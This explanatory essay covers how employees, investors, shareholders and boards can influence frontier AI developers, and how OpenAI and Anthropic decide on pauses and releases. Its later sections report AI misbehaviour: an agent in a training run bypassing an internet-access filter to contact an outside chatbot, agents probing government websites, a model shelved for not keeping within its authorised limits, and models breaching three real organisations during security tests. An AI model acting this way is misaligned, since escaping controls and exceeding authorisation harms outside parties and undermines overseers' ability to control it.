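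Other laws cover some of the people SB 53 leaves out. California already protected employees in any job who report suspected violations of law. The European Union's whistleblower rules apply to breaches of its AI Act and sometimes protect public disclosure, for example when the danger is imminent. Since its listing, Anthropic has also been subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of American public companies who report suspected securities fraud. An engineer who knew that the prospectus misrepresented Anthropic's safety testing could therefore report it with legal protection, whatever her job.

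She might still struggle to show that anyone had misled investors, because the prospectus's broad warnings protect Anthropic against many later complaints. It lists 88 risk factors, and the first discloses that Anthropic's models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill in May 2025 and tried in September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would void agreements in which staff sign away its protections, which would in effect outlaw exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used.

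A separate House proposal could replace some state rules. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the June 2026 draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about model development. The sponsors have since split it up. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would move frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, which one sponsor hoped to get in November. Staff in California could gain or lose protection, depending on whether a final bill keeps SB 53's employee provisions and, if not, how strong their replacements are.

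### Whether automation weakens the threat to leave

A threat to resign works only if the company needs the people making it. Anthropic says Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

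All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the research, and it published the code figures in a document meant to sell shares. If both code figures measured volume, engineers would still be writing 10% of the code themselves, and that 10% would be 4.5 times their whole output in 2024, which is hard to believe. More code is also not the same as more progress, since a model can easily write ten lines where a careful engineer would write two.

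Suppose the research figure is right and Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research. If 30% of the researchers resigned and Claude could continue its share unaided, the company would lose 30% of the remaining 74%, or about 22% of its research. That is less than the 30% it would lose without automation, but still a severe loss. If Claude led 80% of the work, the company would lose only 6% in the same walkout, and management could probably wait for it to end.

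But the models do not yet work unaided. According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If every researcher supervises a share of the models' work, losing 30% of researchers could still reduce the research done by 30%, however much of the code the models write. The strength of the threat depends on how many people the company needs to direct and check the work.

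Each of those people may also become harder to replace. If 20 researchers direct work that once took 200, each accounts for 5% of it instead of 0.5%. Four of them could then make a threat that once needed 40 signatures, and four people can agree more easily than 40. Companies already depend heavily on some individuals. Anthropic, for example, lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

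This counterargument is sound, but it applies most to senior staff. The few people who still matter would probably be close to management and own many shares, and the company could afford to pay them almost anything to stay. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Most of the 700 signatures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 came from ordinary engineers, whose bargaining power is likely to fall. Anthropic means to go further. Mowshowitz identifies self-improving AI as the core of its business plan.

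Automation could also reduce what the public learns. With fewer people watching, a company is more likely to miss early signs of trouble, like the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack. There will also be fewer employees to report such signs to a director or an attorney general.

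## Investors' pressure through funding terms and shareholder votes

A frontier developer that automates its research may need fewer people, but it will need more computing power and money to pay for it. Investors could therefore gain some of the influence that employees lose. While a company is private, investors influence it mainly through the terms of their funding. Once it goes public, anyone can buy its shares, but ordinary buyers get only a vote, a limited right to sue and the option to sell.

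### Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft's power over OpenAI in November 2023 came from its contracts, because it had no seat on the board. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, it was paying its $13 billion investment in instalments, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

Withholding money or computing power might have broken those contracts, but Kahn pointed out that OpenAI's lawyers could not have got to court in time to prevent serious damage. He thought the other investors had far less influence. The venture firms could threaten to pull out of the pending share sale, but doing so would have hurt employees more than the company.

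Microsoft's licence reduced what it would lose if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft could have kept selling products based on OpenAI's existing models, and its job offer to OpenAI's staff would have given it the people to develop new ones.

OpenAI's board had one contractual defence. Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, so in principle it could cut Microsoft off from the most powerful models. This was useless in 2023 because nobody would have believed that OpenAI had built AGI.

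After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. The two companies rewrote their main agreement as part of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring.

| | November 2023 | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft has no right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of its cloud services |
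| OpenAI's technology | Licence excludes AGI | Licence to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees |
| Money | $13 billion promised, only part of it delivered | Roughly 27% of the shares |
| Board | No seat | No right to appoint directors |

Microsoft gave up much of its power to stop OpenAI from working. In return it got a large shareholding and a licence that the nonprofit can no longer end by declaring that AGI has arrived. OpenAI can now buy computing from several suppliers, so none of them could cripple it as quickly as Microsoft could have in 2023. It is unclear whether the new licence would let Microsoft deploy a model that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had told OpenAI to withhold.

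### Money that depends on a change of structure

Investors who had watched OpenAI's board dismiss Altman wrote conditions into their later funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn the investment into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. Unlike money raised by selling shares, debt has to be repaid. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it would probably have had to find new investors to repay the old ones.

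SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a larger condition in March 2025, when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, and SoftBank paid the rest.

Conditions on $20 billion of funding appear to have won investors a new corporate structure, but not everything in OpenAI's original plan. Under pressure from two state attorneys general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and SoftBank still paid in full. Investors evidently cared most about owning ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and could tolerate a nonprofit that chose the directors.

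The deadline may even have helped the two officials. OpenAI needed their non-objection by the end of 2025 and had $20 billion at stake, so it was in a poor position to wait for a court. Each month of delay gave it more reason to make concessions rather than fight. There is no direct evidence that this affected the talks.

OpenAI's management also wanted to restructure, so it is doubtful that investors imposed these conditions on an unwilling company. When a board may resist a change that an executive wants, a contract that makes refusal expensive can help the executive present his own preference as a financial necessity, even though the board keeps its formal authority to refuse. The funding terms probably made the restructuring faster and harder to abandon, whoever wanted it first.

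Both conditions concerned OpenAI's structure, and neither required it to release a model or prevented it from delaying one. But structure affects later decisions about models, as the safety committee's powers show, and investors could similarly make funding conditional on a launch date or a revenue target.

### Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers

Anthropic's largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, have no vote on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% of the outstanding stock just after the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) gives close to 11% and nearly 10%, because it also counts shares that Anthropic may issue later, such as those for employees' stock options. Anthropic (2026) reported that the listing and the private sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before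 costs. Seven technology companies provided more than a fifth of this and bought only Class N shares, which carry no general votes.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other ways to put pressure on Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), each rents computing power to Anthropic, sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and builds or sells competing models. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

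Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected for Anthropic through their marketplaces in 2025. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

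### Plenty of cash, and $900 billion of promises

Anthropic does not urgently need new investors. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. That would bring its June holdings to nearly $250 billion, before counting anything it earned or spent after June. The company could therefore afford to turn down an investor who offered more money on condition that it release a model early.

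Some of the new money replaced funding that suppliers had promised on conditions. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain performance targets. In November, Google paid about $10 billion for shares, leaving $10 billion available under the agreement. AMD, a chipmaker, had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and used its chips, and it paid half of that in November. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion without waiting for the targets or the chips.

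Conditions like these could discourage caution without anyone intending it. For example, if part of Google's remaining $10 billion depends on sales, delaying a popular model could postpone the payment. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

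The commitments to buy computing create a more serious dependence. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026.

Anthropic's cash could cover that first year's payments about three and a half times over, but less than 30% of the total. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investment. The company's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in those 12 months alone. A few months' delay to one model would therefore do little damage, but if Anthropic stopped growing for several years, it could not meet all its payment commitments. Dario Amodei has said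 that if he overestimated the growth in demand by even a year, "then you go bankrupt".

This pressure comes from commitments that Anthropic's managers chose, not from anyone telling the company what to do. Those commitments now make it more expensive for them to slow down. A board that wants to stay free to delay models should probably examine computing contracts as closely as release decisions, because much of the cost of withholding a risky model is already fixed by the time the model is ready.

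A supplier that threatened to cut Anthropic off would also hurt itself. Amazon, for example, would endanger $110 billion of Anthropic's minimum payments and a stake worth about $159 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google account for more than four-fifths of Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies, so losing either would harm it severely. Anthropic has more alternatives than OpenAI had in 2023, but it could not move that much work to another provider in a few weeks.

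It is unclear what these suppliers would want. As a shareholder, Google gains when Anthropic grows. As a supplier, it collects the minimum payments even if Anthropic pauses its work, provided Anthropic stays solvent. But Google also makes Gemini, which might gain customers if Claude were delayed. Anyone who wants Anthropic to move faster or more slowly can't rely on the support of an investor with such mixed interests.

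Lenders get back only what they are owed, however well the company does, so they have less to gain than shareholders from a risky release and more reason to worry about failure. The chipmaker Broadcom has backed much of the borrowing that pays for Anthropic's rented chips, including most of a first deal worth $35 billion. But lenders also want steady revenue, and they worry about bankruptcy, not harm to the public. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will "perform identically" if AI kills everyone, so lenders have no more financial reason than shareholders to guard against that outcome.

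### What a shareholder proposal can achieve

Shareholders in a listed company can ask for a vote on how it uses or develops AI. Under federal Rule 14a-8, someone who has owned at least $25,000 of shares for one year, or $2,000 for three years, can usually have a proposal included in the documents the company sends out before its annual meeting. The company usually doesn't have to act on a proposal, even if it passes.

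Under the rule's waiting period, people who bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026 cannot qualify until they have held them for a year, in November 2027. If the company holds its first annual meeting as a listed company in spring 2027, only people who held voting shares before the listing, such as employees, could qualify.

Amazon's shareholders cast an early vote on the use of AI in May 2019, after some of them objected to the company's sale of facial recognition software to governments. A proposal to stop the sales won about 2% of the vote, and a milder proposal for an independent study of the risks to civil rights won about 27%. Amazon continued selling to the police until June 2020, when it announced a one-year moratorium during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The votes may have kept attention on the issue inside the company, but the protests explain the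 timing much better.

More recent proposals have also done best when they asked for information. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2024, about 36% of votes supported a request for a report on how the company obtains data to train its AI models. A proposal could win at Microsoft or Amazon if enough large funds backed it, but not at Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company, where founders hold a majority of the votes.

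### The arithmetic of founder control

Suppose a founder holds 61% of the votes and opposes a proposal that 60% of the remaining votes support. The proposal receives 23.4% of all votes (60% of 39%). The company can truthfully report that more than three-quarters of votes went against it, even though most of the other votes supported it.

Meta's current figure is somewhat lower. Its *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows that holding companies linked to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had about 56.1% of the votes in October 2026, though he may control more through other holdings. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes. The table assumes that every shareholder votes and that the founders all oppose the proposal.

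| Company | Founders' votes | Result if 60% of the others support it | Result if all the others support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 61% | 23.4% | 39% |
| Meta, October 2026 | 56.1% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Anthropic, counting only the founders' special share | 50.1% | 29.9% | 49.9% |
| No controlling founder | 0% | 60% | 100% |

If a proposal at Meta gets 20% of the total vote, about 46% of the other votes supported it (20% divided by 0.439). News reports that give only the overall percentage can make investors look much less concerned than they are.

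Low totals can also keep a proposal off the ballot in later years. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal that shareholders have already voted on three times in five years if it won less than 25% in the latest vote. When the founder holds 61% of the votes, supporters need about 64% of everyone else's votes to reach that threshold, and when the founder holds 56.1%, they need about 57%. The company may therefore be able to exclude a proposal that a majority of the outside shareholders supported.

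A controlling founder can change a company's share structure quickly, as happened at Meta. On October 19, the board approved a new class of non-voting shares on the unanimous recommendation of a committee of independent directors. The next day, Zuckerberg's holding companies approved the change in writing, so Meta did not need to hold a shareholders' meeting. After the change takes effect in January 2027, every shareholder is due to receive one non-voting Class C share for each existing share.

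Meta's new Class C shares carry no votes, so Zuckerberg can sell them without giving up voting power. He previously lost votes when he sold shares, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each and normally become ordinary shares when he sells them. Meta can also use Class C shares to pay employees or raise money without reducing anyone's voting power. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes an agreement that limits how Zuckerberg can sell his Class C shares, which gives the other shareholders some protection but no additional votes.

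### Investors who asked Meta for caution

The best-documented case of shareholders pressing a frontier developer to be more careful concerns children's safety on social media, not AI models. Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026) describes a proposal, put to a vote at Meta on May 27, 2026, that asked the board to study whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Thirteen religious and institutional investors joined the main proponent, and together they held $800 million of Meta's shares.

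The proponents made a financial argument as well as a moral one. In March a New Mexico court had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading people about safety on its platforms, and a California court had found Meta and Google liable for addictive design. More than 2,400 other lawsuits were pending, and Meta's insurers were refusing to pay. The proponents objected that executives would receive their full bonuses only if Meta reached a value of $9 trillion by 2031, which gave executives a strong reason to pursue growth.

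Proxy Impact put the required growth at roughly 500%, which implies Meta was then worth about $1.5 trillion. The proponents' $800 million stake was about 0.05% of the company, and Zuckerberg's votes alone could defeat them. But their warning about the lawsuits was sound. The Straits Times reported that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists on the subject.

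Meta might have faced the same lawsuits even if it had agreed to the shareholders' request, since a study of executive pay alone would not have made any child safer. The $18 billion was also only about 1.2% of the value implied by Proxy Impact's figures, so an executive who expected growth to earn more than that might have ignored the shareholders even if he had believed them. The investors identified a real risk but could not make the company act on it, and courts imposed the cost only after much of the harm had occurred.

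### The plan to abolish the proposal rule

Shareholders' right to put a proposal to a vote may soon depend on where a company is incorporated. On September 16, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on when a company must include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials. The SEC (2026) argued that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. Without the rule, state law and companies' own charters and bylaws would determine whether a company must include a proposal.

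A company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they would object. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026), the staff had already announced in August that they would stop answering any such requests. Shareholders who want to contest an exclusion must now go to court.

Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that, without the rule, if neither state law nor the company's rules required the company to include a proposal, its supporters could still raise it at the meeting but would generally have to send their own voting documents to other shareholders. That would be too expensive for a religious order with $2,000 of shares, though not for a large hedge fund.

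The SEC also wants to change how companies use proxies, the forms by which shareholders authorise someone else to vote for them. Suppose a pension fund sends most of Amazon's shareholders its own documents asking them to support outside testing of AI models. Holders of half the shares return only Amazon's form, which omits the proposal. Currently, Amazon cannot vote those shares against the proposal if the fund has contacted enough shareholders and met certain notice requirements. Under the SEC's plan, Amazon could vote them against it if it had explained how it intended to vote, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to refuse.

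Opponents of abolishing SEC Rule 14a-8 make a reasonable case. A petition reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* asks the SEC to keep most of the rule. Its signers say the rule has balanced the interests of companies, proponents and voting shareholders for decades. They also want SEC staff to resume reviewing disputes, and say that suspending those reviews led to more lawsuits in 2026.

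The two sides partly agree about what the rule does. Mondaq reports that the SEC objects to the bargaining power the rule gives proponents, who can threaten to file a proposal and then withdraw it in return for a concession. At a founder-controlled company, a proposal cannot win, so it offers little beyond that bargaining power and the publicity around a vote. Abolishing the rule would therefore hurt outside shareholders most at the companies where they already have the least power. The SEC is also proposing to end the public notices in which investors explain their case to one another, such as the one the proponents at Meta filed.

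### SpaceX and the option to sell

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, Financial Express reports. Its founder, Elon Musk, remains in control, and the law where the company is incorporated could make shareholder action especially hard. Musk is also the chief executive, so shareholders who dislike how he develops AI have no separate controlling owner who could overrule him.

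SpaceX has been a Texas corporation since 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of its shares or 3% of the votes, and who ask holders of at least two-thirds of the votes for support. If the SEC abolishes its own rule on shareholder proposals, these state rules will matter much more. Texas also lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. A 3% stake in SpaceX would have been worth more than $50 billion when it listed.

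An unhappy shareholder can still sell, but a sale on the stock exchange takes no money from the company because one investor is paying another. Zinner makes this point about the first trades in Anthropic. Selling hurts the company only if enough people sell to lower the share price, which makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. When US states sold their Unilever shares over the Ben & Jerry's dispute, other investors bought them.

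SpaceX's shareholders own rocket, satellite and AI businesses through the same share, so someone who objects only to xAI's safety record would have to sell their investment in all three. A fund that tracks a stock index generally cannot sell at all.

### Suing a public benefit corporation

Shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike those of SpaceX, can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. xAI once had a similar status as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, but it gave this up by May 2024, less than 18 months after it was founded.

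Many people at Anthropic could now qualify to sue. Its shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, so about 22,500 shares met the $2 million threshold for a listed company. An employee with a large holding could qualify alone, and small investors could qualify by combining their shares. Outstanding shares count under the Delaware statute whether or not they carry votes, so Amazon and Google could apparently sue too.

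OpenAI is still private, and its shareholders must together own at least 2%. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and SoftBank own enough, but both profit from growth.

The law gives directors wide latitude. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model would therefore do best to argue that the directors had not informed themselves, for example because none of them had seen the safety test results.

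Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose demand to inspect certain company records for evidence before they sue, including the minutes of board meetings and the papers directors received. But if management decides on model releases without asking the board, there may be no minutes about those decisions. That gap might support a complaint that the directors failed to oversee the company, though these complaints rarely succeed.

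Even if a shareholder won the suit, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Delaware law lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and a disinterested director who fails to balance the interests properly keeps that protection unless the charter provides otherwise. A court order to reconsider or delay a release would be more useful, but the shareholder would have to learn of the release early enough to request it.

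Investors who want less caution have the same right. One of them could argue that Anthropic's directors had sacrificed too much profit by withholding a model. That suit would be hard to win for the same reasons, and harder still at OpenAI, where directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. In both companies the law mainly leaves directors free to decide, whether they are careful or careless.

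### Why a diversified investor might prefer delay

Someone who owns shares across the economy has more to lose from an AI disaster than someone who owns shares only in the company that caused it. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and delaying a model for more testing would cost it $30 billion. Without the delay, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer and reduce the combined value of all listed companies, including the developer, by $5 trillion.

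If the delay removes the risk, it saves the developer's own shareholders an average of $15 billion but costs them $30 billion, so an investor who owns only the developer should want the model released. Across all listed companies, the delay saves an average of $50 billion, so an investor who owns a slice of every company should want to wait. With these numbers, the first investor prefers delay only if the risk of disaster is above 2%, and the second if it is above 0.6%.

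A diversified investor has more reason to favor a delay if it also owns the developer's rivals. If half of the $30 billion would go to other listed AI companies as customers switched, the investor would lose only $15 billion from the delay and would prefer to wait at any risk above 0.3%. Frontier developers give competition as their main reason for not slowing down alone, but it matters much less to an investor that owns all the competitors. The argument is weaker for an industry-wide slowdown, because AI companies and their suppliers make up a large part of the stock market and the investor would lose on many of them at once.

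Investors with long-term obligations have a similar reason for caution. A pension fund that must pay a 30-year-old worker in 2065 gains little from a higher share price next quarter if lawsuits or a political backlash follow. The shareholders who pressed Meta over child safety made this kind of argument.

Managers of diversified funds have much weaker incentives than their clients. In the example with a 1% risk, delay makes shareholders as a whole $20 billion better off on average. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $200 million for its clients. If the manager charges 0.05% a year, that adds $100,000 to its annual fees, which would hardly pay for one specialist to study the model. The manager also lacks the developer's test results and may want the developer as a client.

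Large funds that invest their own country's or members' money have less of this problem. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, supported a 2024 proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. It won about 37% of the vote, a strong result for a first attempt. But the proposal was only for disclosure, which is much easier for a fund to support than delaying a profitable model.

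## Who decides to pause training or withhold a model

A diversified investor might want a risky model delayed, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's published procedures for such decisions give investors no role. At both companies, staff test the model, the chief executive makes the final decision, and directors mostly review it afterwards. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had paused training or held back a model at least five times in total, so the procedures can be compared with what happened.

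### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules, and OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed it in May as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A release goes through five steps.

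1. Staff run automated tests on the model and report what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, or asks for more tests.
3. If the model has reached one of those levels, staff report on the safeguards. The group then recommends a release, further checks or stronger protection.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. He may accept whatever risk remains.
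5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and it has the power to halt the release.

The advisory group depends heavily on the chief executive it advises. He or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. He can also decide without hearing from the group, because the framework denies it any power to "filibuster". But overruling the group would be hard to hide from employees, since they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive details.

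The framework gives the SSC "visibility" into this process but does not require its approval for release. However, OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, an early model trained to reason at length, before its release.

Decisions about training get much less attention. None of the five steps requires anyone to approve the start of a training run. The main restriction during development is that OpenAI must halt further work on a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model at the High level needs most of its safeguards only before release, although OpenAI must secure it against theft during development.

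### How Anthropic decides, and what its board hears

Kevin Frazier, the law lecturer who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to decide on releases. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the board, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

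Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The two officials do not have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) until they have approved it. They must then include their decision and the internal criticism. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to show the directors that analysis before the launch. The trustees may still hear of a launch early, as they reportedly did with Claude Mythos, because they get regular briefings and the trust's terms give it notice of some board actions.

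The board and the trust have a veto in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but that its own model adds little, because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the risk report. This gives real power to the trustees, who otherwise have no authority over management. But the people who want to proceed also write the report, and they can avoid the vote by justifying the decision mainly on other grounds.

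Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to ask for an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, but fewer people can now spot a misleading argument.

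The two companies differ most in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group advises on changes to the framework and chief executive Sam Altman decides, just as he does on a model. OpenAI also has a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California and European law, and material changes to it go to the SSC "for oversight". Altman can therefore change a safety rule that constrains him unless the SSC or the board stops him.

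### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's board had to deal with a change to the company's safety policy in February 2026. The company had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. The new version, published on February 24, omitted that promise.

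Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or rivals. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build some of the protections that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

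The timing suggests a more immediate reason as well, because the new policy released Anthropic from an obligation it was close to incurring. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and no longer promised the formal case. Anthropic may simply have been replacing a threshold that nobody could measure, and it did publish a report on the newest model's capacity for sabotage.

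Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise to pause was never absolute. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first, but came to prefer a policy that was honest about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

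They still see a loss, because breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. Anthropic also lost the trust of some people who had taken the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This would have been easy to do, and it would have made the directors responsible for a decision they now mostly hear about after it is made.

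The current rule on amendments appears to have already applied in February, in which case the board approved the change after consulting the trust. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither body. Williams and Freund say Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic led the drafting. It is not known how any director voted or whether the trustees objected.

Until April, the directors the trustees had chosen were a minority of the board, so the trustees could not have relied on them. The trust still has only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. To restore the promise, it would have to persuade the directors, and the chief executive would normally have to propose the change.

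There is no public sign that investors asked for the rewrite or that employees campaigned against it. In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and it did pause within a few months.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. On August 7, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks. This pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path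 to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

OpenAI's rules gave management less choice than the announcements might suggest. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, and the older framework requires a halt at the Critical level until suitable safeguards exist. Altman had to stop at least some work, specify those safeguards or change the rule. Axios reported in August that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules. On September 1 the company formally rated Astra Critical, and two days later began releasing it to selected organisations with its advanced hacking capabilities restricted.

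The company is known to have lost a few weeks of training to the first pause, which did not keep Astra off the market for long. A written rule may have helped bring about the pause, but the company that had to obey the rule also decided what would satisfy it.

The second pause went further. On September 20, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents' probing of US government websites over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier.

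The two explanations could both be true, because a second escape would have been much more embarrassing while OpenAI was admitting to the first. If the agent's escape was enough to trigger the pause, OpenAI's internal monitoring worked, but outsiders deserve part of the credit if the company acted because it expected a reaction from the government and the press. OpenAI kept the decision to resume for itself, saying it would do so when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

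Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest of the five cases of a company withholding a finished product because of its own tests.

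OpenAI probably also gave up the most, because it lost a chance to compete directly with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had just released that model, and Mowshowitz judged it to be clearly the best available and likely to remain so until OpenAI released version 6.2. The setback may have lasted only until the next version.

### Anthropic's pause and Meta's delay

Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several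 weeks. Other training could continue, so this was a much narrower step than OpenAI's September pause.

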